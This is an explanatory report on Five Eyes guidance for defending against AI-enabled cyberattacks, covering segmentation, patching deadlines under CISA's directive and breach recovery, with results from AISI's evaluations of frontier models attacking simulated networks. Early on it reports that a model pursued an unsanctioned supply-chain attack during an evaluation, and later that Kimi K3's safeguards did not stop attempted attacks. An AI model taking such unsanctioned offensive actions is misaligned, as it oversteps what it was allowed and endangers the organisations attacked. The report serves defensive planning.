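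ASD also treated suppliers as part of the attack surface. It advised organisations to buy only from reputable suppliers with a demonstrated commitment to security, and to ask them how they use AI to find and fix flaws. It said organisations that had already checked their suppliers should do so again because the threat had changed. The signatories left advice on suppliers out of their practical actions, although an attacker can enter through a supplier's software without touching the customer's own gateway. AI models have already attempted this kind of attack, known as a supply-chain attack, without being instructed to. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of AISI's cyber evaluations.

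The statement went further on access rights than ASD had in April. ASD recommended the principle "never trust, always verify", but none of its four headings dealt with accounts and permissions. New Zealand's NCSC covered them two weeks later in *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026). It told network defenders to disable unused accounts, use multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), segment networks and uninstall unused applications. Australia and New Zealand had together asked for nearly everything in these three actions before the end of April.

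### Defence in depth

The signatories ask for defence in depth because, they say, resilience "cannot depend on a single solution or technology". Several imperfect layers can work well together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an attacker has to get past the gateway, the login and the internal firewall, and that each stops four attackers out of five. If the layers fail independently, the share of attackers who get through all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125.

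That result depends on the three layers working independently. Suppose the IT manager uses the same administrator password for all three, and one attacker in ten steals it. Those attackers get through every layer, and the total share who succeed rises to nearly 11%. The firm's three products then provide something much closer to one layer of protection. Buying more products would barely improve the figure, but using separate passwords would bring it back down.

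The other weakness is that an attacker can keep trying. If an attacker could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 125 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 55%. Real attempts on the same network are not independent, since a defence that blocks one attempt will often block the next. But AI makes it easier to repeat attempts, so the firm can't rely on low odds alone. It also needs someone to notice the failed attempts and shut the attacker out.

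Detection also needs more than one layer. AISI's engineers let AI agents search for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same defences as the original. AISI reported that a basic commercial alerting system raised no alarm about anything the agents did, so an organisation relying on that system alone would have missed the activity.

### How far AI models get inside a network

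AISI's best-known tests measure what an AI model can do once it is inside a network. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines across four subnets, or sections of the network. The model starts with a foothold inside, much like the attacker who has just taken over the gateway. It must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

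In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results were still improving when it reached its computing limit, so AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

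The test was easier than a real attack in important ways. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The designers had also made sure a complete route to the end existed, whereas good segmentation on a real network might leave none. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

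Other outside testers ran similar exercises before the model's release. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's report on the model, Mythos Preview got through one private test network from end to end. That network had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords or other credentials. The model failed to find new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. This is probably the best evidence for the agencies' advice, because the first network's weaknesses are largely the ones they ask organisations to remove.

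### Whether segmentation stopped the model

Later in April, ASD (2026) wrote that the model in AISI's tests frequently failed to progress where segmentation or more complex environments were introduced, particularly between office IT and operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). ASD took this to support the view that existing controls, properly implemented, remain "an effective friction" against AI-enabled attacks.

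AISI's own account supports much less than that. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI did not name segmentation as the cause. The Last Ones also had several network sections, and the model got through them in three attempts. ASD may have seen results that AISI did not publish. But testers would have to run the same attack on the same network with and without the internal barriers to measure the effect of segmentation, and neither ASD nor AISI described such a comparison.

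The failure on Cooling Tower did not last long anyway. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both networks. Evaluators reported further results over the summer:

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
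| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | No result given |
| Two best publicly released models | July 2026, updated in August | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | No result given |

The last two rows come from CAISI (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with AISI to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights, so Kimi K3's single success may matter more to ordinary firms than the higher scores. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it on their own machines, where Moonshot can't monitor or block its use. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the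 evaluators' tests.

A model that succeeds only one time in ten can still be useful to an attacker if each attempt costs little. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These models stalled before the end, so the figures are not the cost of a successful attack. But if a model that succeeds one time in ten cost $85 per attempt, an attacker would spend an average of $850 per success, which is very little compared with what a criminal could demand for returning a company's data.

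### The newest models

Later results from 2026 are even less reassuring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, Astra built an attack that began when a browser opened a web file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control.

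In an attack like this, a dispatcher who opens the wrong page could let an attacker in even if the freight firm has scrapped its gateway, and limiting the dispatcher's rights on the laptop may not keep the attacker from controlling it. The divisions between the laptop and the database would still hinder the attacker, as would the limits on what the dispatcher's account can do in the booking system. The firm therefore needs these internal controls even after it has fixed the edge of its network.

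The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, a limit that readers of OpenAI's announcement might not expect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. The two companies tested different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so both companies' findings can be right. Few freight firms have fully hardened systems in either sense.

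OpenAI has restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to selected users. The time this gives defenders depends on how quickly open models, which are freely available, catch up. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Astra, open models would match it between January and April 2027. However, AISI cautioned that open models may not reproduce the biggest recent jumps on the same schedule.

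ASD's reassurance therefore holds only in a weaker form. Closing off routes still makes an attacker's work harder, and no published AISI result contradicts that. But AISI's tests are no longer evidence that a divided network will stop a frontier model. In May, AISI was still working on test networks with active defences, and by late October its blog had announced no results from them.

Irregular's tests suggest that defenders may have an advantage in detection. Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, but in only 52% of the tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set of tasks was small, so this may not hold more widely, but it suggests that the freight firm should make its internal firewall raise an alert as well as block the connection. The gateway has no legitimate reason to contact the database server, so a single attempt should be enough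 to justify waking someone up.

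## Installing security updates faster

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies ask organisations to "accelerate patching processes", because only a patch removes a flaw, while an internal firewall limits what an attacker can do with it. They write that delay is riskiest for "operational systems with long update cycles" and ask organisations to prioritise their updates accordingly. They set no deadline, although less than two weeks earlier CISA, one of the six agencies, had given US federal agencies deadlines measured in days.

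### How the race works

Suppose the maker of the freight firm's upload software finds the file-name flaw and releases a patch. An attacker compares the new version with the old one and sees that the program now rejects any file name longer than 255 characters. The maker probably added that check because long names caused trouble, so the attacker knows where to look. The attacker sends longer and longer names to a private copy of the old version until it crashes, then works out how to use the crash to take control of the server. Once the exploit works, a simple program can search the internet for upload pages and try it on every one. The freight firm is safe from this attacker if it installs the patch before the search reaches it.

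AI helps the attacker most in the middle of this sequence, with reading the change and building the exploit. It can also help the maker write the patch sooner. But an attacker who didn't know about the flaw only starts work when the patch comes out, so an earlier patch doesn't give the freight firm more time to install it before that attacker is ready.

If attackers find the flaw first, the firm has no patch to install. Installing the patch quickly once it is released still matters, because more attackers may exploit the flaw after it becomes public. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches came out in late July 2025, and three more exploited it afterwards.

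### How fast attackers and defenders are

Most of the recent figures come from three companies. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimates the average time from a patch to the first exploitation. Its estimate for 2025 is in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). VulnCheck, a security company with its own list of exploited flaws, counts from when a flaw is published in the CVE system, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its latest figures are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

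Verizon's yearly report on data breaches covers how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises the 2026 edition.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
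| Mean time from patch to exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) | Help Net Security |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of CVE publication | 29% (2025) | 23% (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | Garrity |
| KEV flaws that organisations fully patched | 38% (2024) | 26% (2025) | CyberScoop |
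| Median time to patch a KEV flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | CyberScoop |
| KEV flaws that the median organisation had to patch | 11 (2024) | 16 (2025) | CyberScoop |

Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018. A few flaws exploited long before their patches can make the average negative, even if attackers exploit most flaws after a patch exists. Suppose they exploit one flaw 58 days before its patch and three others 10 days after. The mean is −7 days, yet a firm that patched within a week would have been protected against three of the four.

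VulnCheck found that the median time to exploitation fell by a third, but that attackers exploited a smaller share of flaws on or before the day of publication. Garrity also found that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to the figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The median could have fallen because attackers exploited fewer very old flaws, even if they attacked new ones no sooner. Evidence of exploitation often takes months to surface, so these numbers may still change.

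The agencies' claim that AI is shortening the interval is therefore plausible but not well measured. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI has cut attackers' time from months to hours, but gives no measurement. It also notes that the data come from 2025, before the latest frontier models. Kutscher, whose company investigates breaches, did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

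The evidence that defenders are too slow is much stronger. In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that vulnerabilities were a more common way in than stolen credentials. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a KEV vulnerability, meaning one that attackers are known to use. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon also found 60% to 70% of these vulnerabilities still open a week after organisations detected them, a share that has hardly changed in years.

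Defenders seem to be falling behind because their workload has grown, rather than because they are doing less. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. A case is one flaw on one system, so a flaw on 50 laptops counts as 50 cases. The median time to close a case stayed at nine days, but the number of cases rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more systems.

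The nine-day figure and Verizon's 43 days can both be true. The freight firm might patch most of its laptops in nine days but take 43 to reach the one that a driver keeps in a lorry, and an attacker needs only one unpatched laptop to get in.

Abbasi concludes that hiring more people or buying more tools for the same manual process can't close the gap, and that organisations need automated repair. Qualys sells products for this, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the records suggest that telling people to hurry won't be enough.

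### "Patch every day" and the "patch wave"

Before the joint statement, three of its signatories had published more specific advice, and they did not agree on how selective organisations should be.

Australia's ASD went furthest, telling organisations on 9 April to adopt a "patch every day" mentality, particularly for anything exposed to the internet. It suggested considering applying all patches regardless of severity ratings, because attackers can chain minor flaws together and the people who assign the ratings may not keep up with the number of new flaws. The second problem is already visible in the United States. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that since April 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which runs the national vulnerability database, has promptly analysed only priority flaws.

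ASD accepted that daily patching would have drawbacks. It advised organisations to schedule more frequent outages and to reconsider how long they test a patch before installing it. It also suggested using cloud software, which the provider patches. If the freight firm used a cloud booking system, the provider would patch the server, and the firm would only have to keep its staff's laptops and browsers up to date.

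On 1 May, the UK NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across every kind of software. He argued that software makers have neglected old flaws for decades and that AI is now exposing this backlog much faster than people could. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, discoveries that would once have taken years could come much sooner. Firefox was an early example. A security executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* said the browser's maker had just fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found with the previous Claude model.

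Later figures support Whitehouse's forecast, at least in part. Garrity counted 45% more published CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Much of the increase in published CVEs may still be to come, because Anthropic had reported about 23,000 findings from its Glasswing project, but only 126 had become published CVEs.

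The UK NCSC recommends updating by default, which SQ Magazine identifies as the first principle of the agency's vulnerability guidance. This means turning on automatic updates wherever possible, including for embedded devices such as cameras, so that nobody has to decide on each update. The agency also recommends hot patching, which changes a program while it is running and avoids a restart. In May, Microsoft turned on hot patching by default for eligible Windows devices that organisations manage through its Intune service, as NHS Digital told British health organisations.

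For systems that can't safely update themselves, Whitehouse advised organisations to start with those that face the internet and work inwards, and to rank the remaining updates by risk. National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’* adds that organisations should install updates even faster when attackers are already using a critical flaw.

### CISA's deadlines

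CISA made ranking by risk compulsory for federal civilian agencies on 10 June, in a binding directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). Officials summed up the approach as "patch smarter, not harder". The directive replaces a system in which deadlines were usually two or three weeks and occasionally much shorter, for reasons outsiders often had to guess. Agencies now answer four yes-or-no questions about each vulnerability:

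- **KEV status:** has CISA listed the flaw as exploited in real attacks?
- **Exposure:** can strangers reach the affected system over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automation:** can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** does the exploit give total control of the software, or all the information on the system, rather than something more limited?

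CISA publishes answers to every question except the one about exposure, which depends on where an agency puts the system. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two machines at the same agency.

Press accounts have caused some confusion about the shortest deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gave the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, and Paubox described the three-day rule only for that case. In fact any three are enough. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, sets out all 16 combinations in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*. They reduce to this:

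| Deadline | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the KEV catalogue and gives total control, and is also exposed, automatable or both |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in the KEV catalogue or gives total control, but not both |
| 14 days | In the KEV catalogue, with at most one other criterion; or exposed, and either automatable or gives total control |
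| 60 days | Only exposed; only automatable; or automatable and gives total control |
| Next major upgrade or rebuild | None of the four; or only gives total control |

The check for intruders, which CISA calls forensic triage, is there because a patch doesn't remove anyone already inside. If an attacker used the flaw on Monday to create an account, that account will still work after the firm installs the patch on Wednesday.

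The directive doesn't bind the freight firm, but CISA (2026) recommends the same approach to any organisation. Two invented flaws show how the firm could use it. The first is the file-name flaw in the upload page. The page is on the internet, an attacker can automate the whole attack, and the exploit gives total control of the server. CISA hasn't yet listed the flaw, so it meets three of the four criteria and the firm has three days to fix it.

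If the firm takes the upload page off the public internet, the flaw meets only two criteria, automation and total control, and the deadline becomes 60 days. Inside Privacy notes that deadlines change as the facts do. If CISA then adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, the deadline returns to three days, even if the page is still off the public internet, and the firm should also look for intruders.

The second flaw is in a route-planning program on the dispatchers' laptops. Someone with an ordinary account on a laptop can use the flaw to become the administrator and control the whole machine. Attackers can't reach the laptops from the internet, they can't reliably automate the attack because they first need an account, and nobody has yet seen the flaw used. The flaw meets only one criterion, total control, so the patch can wait until the firm next upgrades or rebuilds the laptops. If CISA lists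 the flaw, the firm has 14 days to install the patch.

Before issuing the directive, CISA analysed how the tiers would work at one large agency, which it didn't name. CyberScoop reports that only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA's Chris Butera told reporters that the deferrals should free up time for the urgent patches. This is encouraging, but one agency may not be typical.

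Agencies had 60 days to update their processes and have 180 days to meet the deadlines. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) gives the resulting compliance date as 7 December 2026.

### Patching everything or choosing

ASD's advice would be for the freight firm to consider patching the route-planning program immediately, while under CISA's table it could leave the flaw open for a year or more. Both agencies signed the statement, whose advice to prioritise updates sounds closer to CISA's position. The statement sets no deadline, possibly in part because a shared one would have been hard to write when two of the signatories had just given such different advice.

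Choosing which patches to install first matters because time is limited. Suppose 200 patches arrive at once and the freight firm's IT manager can install and check ten a day. In random order, the patch for the upload page will wait about ten days on average. If the manager installs the most important patches first, it will go in on the first day.

The case for patching everything is that CISA's method rates each flaw separately, whereas attackers combine them. CISA's table puts the route-planning flaw in the lowest tier because an attacker can't use it from outside the laptop. But an attacker who tricks a dispatcher into running a malicious file gains access to an ordinary account on the laptop, and can then use the flaw to take over the whole machine, including any passwords stored on it.

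According to Paubox, CISA puts the edge of the network first because attackers who are already inside mostly use legitimate tools instead of software flaws, and segmentation and strong logins are better defences against that. That reasoning reflects how human attackers have behaved, though, and finding new flaws inside a network used to take rare skill. GPT-6 Astra took over a hardened operating system using the kind of flaw that CISA's table lets agencies defer. If attackers get cheap access to such models, CISA may have to move flaws like this into a faster tier.

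Better models could also shorten some deadlines without any change to the rules. Once an AI agent can reliably carry out an attack that used to need a person, the answer to CISA's question about whether the attack can be automated becomes yes. The deadline for fixing an exposed flaw that gives an attacker total control would then drop from 14 days to three, provided CISA updates its published answer in time.

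The UK NCSC's approach resolves a good part of the disagreement, because what patching mostly takes is people's attention. The freight firm can let its laptops and browsers update automatically every night without ranking anything, which would fix the route-planning flaw with almost no effort. It can then save the IT manager's time for systems where a bad update would stop the business, and use CISA's questions to decide which of those systems to update first.

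### Whether three days is realistic

Tod Beardsley used to run the section of CISA responsible for the KEV catalogue and now works at the security company runZero. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage a three-day deadline today, according to CyberScoop. He also expects such deadlines to be frequent. This is consistent with CISA's figure of 1%, since a large agency with 5,000 new vulnerabilities a year would have 50 urgent ones, or about one a week.

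In a post for runZero, Beardsley and a colleague called the directive's three-day turnaround across the government "Herculean" but thought AI-driven threats demanded it. They were more worried about how agencies will define "publicly exposed". They asked, for example, whether a system becomes exposed when someone discovers a flaw that makes the firewall in front of it let everything through. If so, a database behind that firewall would count as exposed even though nobody has touched it. Since exposure can shorten a deadline from 60 days to three, agencies short of staff have a reason to interpret the term narrowly.

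Many organisations would miss the deadline because they scan for vulnerabilities too rarely to find the flaw in time. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* that most businesses scan once a month or, at best, once a week, and some only once a quarter. A firm that scans monthly may not know for weeks that it has the flaw. An accurate list of its systems and a daily scan would probably do it more good than a promise to patch in three days.

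Haber and Beardsley both work for companies that sell products for these problems, but Verizon's figures support their doubts, since a median of 43 days is much longer than three days. The number of agencies that comply after 7 December will be the fairest test of those doubts.

### When patching causes the outage

An outage at the NSA, one of the six signatories, showed how patching can go wrong. NSANet, the agency's classified internal network, was offline on 17 November 2026. Toropin and Tucker (2026), in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*, reported for the Associated Press that the NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities still worked.

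The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources soon linked the outage more specifically to patching vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

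The incident shows that even an agency with great technical expertise can lose a major network while patching it, and most firms have fewer experts to get them back online. It isn't evidence against CISA's deadlines, because the directive doesn't cover national security systems. Officials also haven't explained whether the patch was faulty, whether staff installed it badly or whether they skipped tests to save time.

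The freight firm can compare the two risks using rough numbers. Suppose one patch in 50 would break the booking system for 20 hours, and two weeks of testing would catch the problem. Installing patches untested would then cause an average of 24 minutes of downtime per patch. A successful attack would cause about 50 hours.

| | Upload page flaw | Obscure internal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack per day (invented) | 0.5% | 0.005% |
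| Chance over two weeks | 6.8% | 0.07% |
| Average downtime from waiting two weeks | 3.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| Average downtime from patching untested | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Better choice | Patch at once | Test first |

The result favours CISA's selective approach over treating every patch alike, at least for systems where a bad patch does a lot of damage. It leaves out stolen data, and including it would strengthen the case for speed. The firm also has a middle option between no testing and two weeks of it. It can install a patch on one machine in the morning, check that bookings still work, and update the rest that evening. It should also keep a copy of the old version, so that a bad patch takes an hour to recover from instead of 20.

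### Systems that can't stop

This compromise doesn't work for the systems with long update cycles that the agencies single out. They probably mean operational technology in places such as waterworks, factories and power stations. The owner of such a system may be unable to install a patch for months, even if the system is still supported and the patch is ready.

A water company, for example, might use a controller to run the pumps at a treatment works. If the controller's maker releases a patch in March, the company may have to wait until the works shuts down for maintenance in October, because installing the patch means restarting the controller, which stops the pumps. The maker also has to confirm that the patch works with the company's set-up. After installation, engineers must check that every valve and alarm still responds correctly, because an error could flood a tank or put too much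 chlorine in the water. If the company has only one controller, it can't try the patch on one machine before the rest, and hot patching is unlikely to be available for equipment like this.

"Patch every day" is no use to this water company. CISA's table fits better, provided the controller is isolated. If attackers have never used the flaw and can't automate the attack, CISA would let the patch wait for the next major upgrade. But if the flaw can be automated and gives attackers total control, the deadline becomes three days as soon as CISA lists it, even on an isolated system. CISA's directive doesn't legally bind the company, but AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to adopt the directive's measures.

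In the meantime, the company can isolate the controller and switch off the vulnerable function if the pumps don't need it. Neither step removes the flaw, so an attacker could still exploit it by taking over a computer that is allowed to connect to the controller.

A second controller would let engineers patch one while the other runs the pumps, so the company would no longer have to wait until October. The controller would cost far more than the patch, so the board would have to decide whether avoiding seven months of exposure is worth the money.

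## Preparing for breaches that will occur

In the last of their five practical actions, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies ask organisations to test their response plans, train their teams and focus on fast containment and recovery. Even a firm that installs every patch on the day it comes out can be breached through a flaw that has no patch. The agencies say that "Breaches will occur" and that preparedness can keep a breach from growing into a major operational and financial crisis.

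The agencies still want firms to prevent breaches, and the other four actions all help to keep attackers out or limit what they can reach. But those measures will sometimes fail, and a firm can do a lot beforehand to reduce the damage when they do.

For a single firm, "will occur" is true only over a long enough period. The Dutch NCSC estimated in *Recover from cyberincidents* (2024) that about one organisation in five has a cyber incident each year that causes damage or downtime. If a firm faced that risk independently every year, its chance of at least one such incident would be 67% over five years and 89% over ten. Because attackers hit some organisations repeatedly, the real figures are probably lower for most firms, but they are still high enough to plan for.

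### Why zero-days strengthen the case

The agencies expect more unknown flaws to emerge, including zero-days. Suppose attackers try to enter the freight firm ten times a year through flaws that have patches and once through a zero-day. If the firm installs every patch, it still faces one attempt. If AI doubles both numbers, it faces two. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) similarly said that patching alone cannot solve the problem. Disconnecting a machine or restoring a backup works equally well whichever flaw the attacker used.

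This argument is mostly about future attacks. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the UK in the year to August 2026 still relied on familiar methods: known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and tricking staff. But known flaws are a reason to prepare too, as well as zero-days, because a firm that takes 43 days to install a patch is exposed in the meantime.

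### Containing an attack

Suppose the freight firm's internal firewall raises an alert at 11 on a Friday night because a dispatcher's laptop is trying to reach the database server. An intruder is preparing to run ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key.

Containment means stopping the intruder from getting any further. The IT manager disconnects the laptop from the network but leaves it switched on, since its memory may hold evidence that a shutdown would erase. The IT manager then disables the dispatcher's account and ends its open sessions. Changing the password alone may not be enough, because on some systems an open session keeps working afterwards. The IT manager also has to look for other accounts that the intruder controls, because the intruder, who now knows that the firm has noticed, can return through any that remain.

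If the intruder has already reached several machines, the safest step may be to disconnect the whole office, including the booking system, even though this stops the business before anyone knows whether the shutdown was necessary. The IT manager can do this within minutes if the board has already given them the authority. Otherwise, only the divisions inside the network limit the intruder's spread while someone contacts a director for approval.

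The UK NCSC added detail that the statement lacks when it published guidance on disruptive attacks about five weeks later. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes the guidance's three stages. In the first hours and days, the organisation defends itself, settles who is in charge and gets control of communications. It then works towards "minimum viable operations", the least it needs to function, using temporary workarounds if necessary. Finally, it rebuilds more securely and fixes whatever let the attacker in. The agency also recommends bringing in, at the start, a response company that it has vetted, and the freight firm would do well to choose one in advance.

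The UK NCSC's *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* warns organisations against announcing that there is no known impact on staff or personal data, because investigators may later find otherwise. The freight firm's head of sales will probably want to send customers that message on Saturday morning. Staff also shouldn't discuss the response by company email if the intruder might be reading it, so they need one another's phone numbers on paper.

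### Working without computers

In 2025 the UK NCSC urged companies to keep paper or offline copies of their contingency plans, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. A company can't read its plan if the only copy is on a server the attacker has encrypted. The freight firm's folder might hold phone numbers, blank booking forms and a list of the next day's deliveries, printed every evening.

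Suppose the firm normally makes 400 deliveries a day and could make 200 using paper records. Rebuilding the booking system would take ten days from scratch, or three with tested backups.

| Preparation | Days without the system | Deliveries per day in that time | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Paper plan only | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Tested backups only | 3 | 0 | 1,200 |
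| Both | 3 | 200 | 600 |

The paper plan saves fewer deliveries than the backups, but it costs very little. It also takes some pressure off the people restoring systems, who might otherwise reconnect the booking system before it is safe.

### Restoring from backups

An offline backup is a copy that nobody can reach over the network, such as disks in a safe. It matters because an intruder with administrator rights can delete or encrypt any connected backup.

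Even with a good offline copy, recovery from an attack is slower than recovery from a fire. The consulting firm PwC argues that many organisations overlook this because they rely on plans for the physical loss of their systems. The freight firm can trust its last backup after a fire, but after an attack it has to check the backup for the intruder's tools. It also can't trust the servers that would hold the restored data or the service that checks staff logins. An intruder who still controls the login service can create a new administrator account on every machine the firm rebuilds, so the firm has to restore a clean login service before anything else.

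This could push the freight firm's restoration past the board's limit of 48 hours. With a spare key in the safe, restoration would take 46 hours, but if checking the backups takes another 20, the total rises to 66. The team skipped this check in the Saturday test because they knew nobody had attacked the backups.

The UK's Department for Education tells schools to put confidence in their systems ahead of speed, to bring services back in stages, and to ask outside IT suppliers for written assurance that systems are safe. This is compatible with the Five Eyes agencies' focus on fast recovery, because a firm that reconnects too early may have to disconnect again. The freight firm can save time more safely by keeping clean spare machines ready and arranging in advance for someone to inspect the backups.

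### Practising the plan

Ralph B, a chief technology officer at the UK NCSC, compared preparing for an attack to training for a marathon, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He said that reading about the race and buying the equipment are a good start, but only running prepares you for the day. He recommended practising shutdowns and restarts, switching to standby systems, and rebuilding from backups.

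He also thought realistic simulations were more useful than tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. In a tabletop exercise, the freight firm's IT manager can say "we restore from backup" and everyone moves on, whereas attempting the restore in a simulation would show the team that the key is on the encrypted server. A tabletop exercise may still be enough for directors, whose main job during an attack is to make decisions.

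Training also has to cover more than one person. The UK NCSC's guide for chief executives, *Responding to a cyber incident*, advises putting staff welfare at the top of the response plan, because the effects of an incident can last for months and exhausted people make poor decisions. The freight firm has one IT manager, who can't work for 66 hours without sleep. Having a second person who knows how to restore the booking system may help the firm more than another security product.

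The agencies have offered little hard evidence that rehearsals and tested backups reduce losses. In October 2025, the UK NCSC's Richard Horne said that more organisations were able to keep operating after a successful attack because they had prepared, according to Computer Weekly. He is well placed to know, but he gave no figures.

Horne (2024), in *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, cited insurers' research on prevention. Organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme of basic security measures, were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference may exist because careful firms are more likely to adopt the scheme.

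A good study of preparation would compare how long similar firms took to recover from similar attacks, with and without rehearsals. In the meantime, the argument for testing is mostly common sense. If a key is missing, it is better for the team to spend five hours on the problem during a test on a quiet Saturday than for the firm to lose five hours of business during an attack.

### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

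The 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how a breach can become an operational and financial crisis. The company halted production for five weeks and needed a government-backed loan package to stabilise its operations, according to Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025).

Constantin writes that JLR reported direct costs of about £196 million, roughly £39 million for each week of the halt. Those costs don't include losses at other companies, such as suppliers whose parts JLR couldn't use. The UK NCSC said the attack was one reason the British economy grew only 0.1% in the third quarter of 2025.

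Chatham House reports how long the halt lasted but not what slowed the recovery. Checking backups and rebuilding the login service would slow down any large company. A car factory probably has a further difficulty, because its systems for ordering parts, running the production line and shipping finished cars must all work together before it can build at a normal rate. This is an inference from how such factories operate, and JLR's investigators may have found other causes.

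If it is right, a plan for working on paper would help a car factory much less than the freight firm, because dispatchers can take bookings by phone but a modern production line can't be run on paper. Such a company depends more on restoring its systems quickly, and should spend more on practising this.

The attack shows how much an attack could cost before models like Mythos Preview existed. It took place months before Anthropic announced that model, and it isn't evidence that criminals were using frontier AI. Chatham House describes the alleged attackers as criminals, including some from within the UK, with investigators also examining possible Russian links.

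### From "assume breach" to "breaches will occur"

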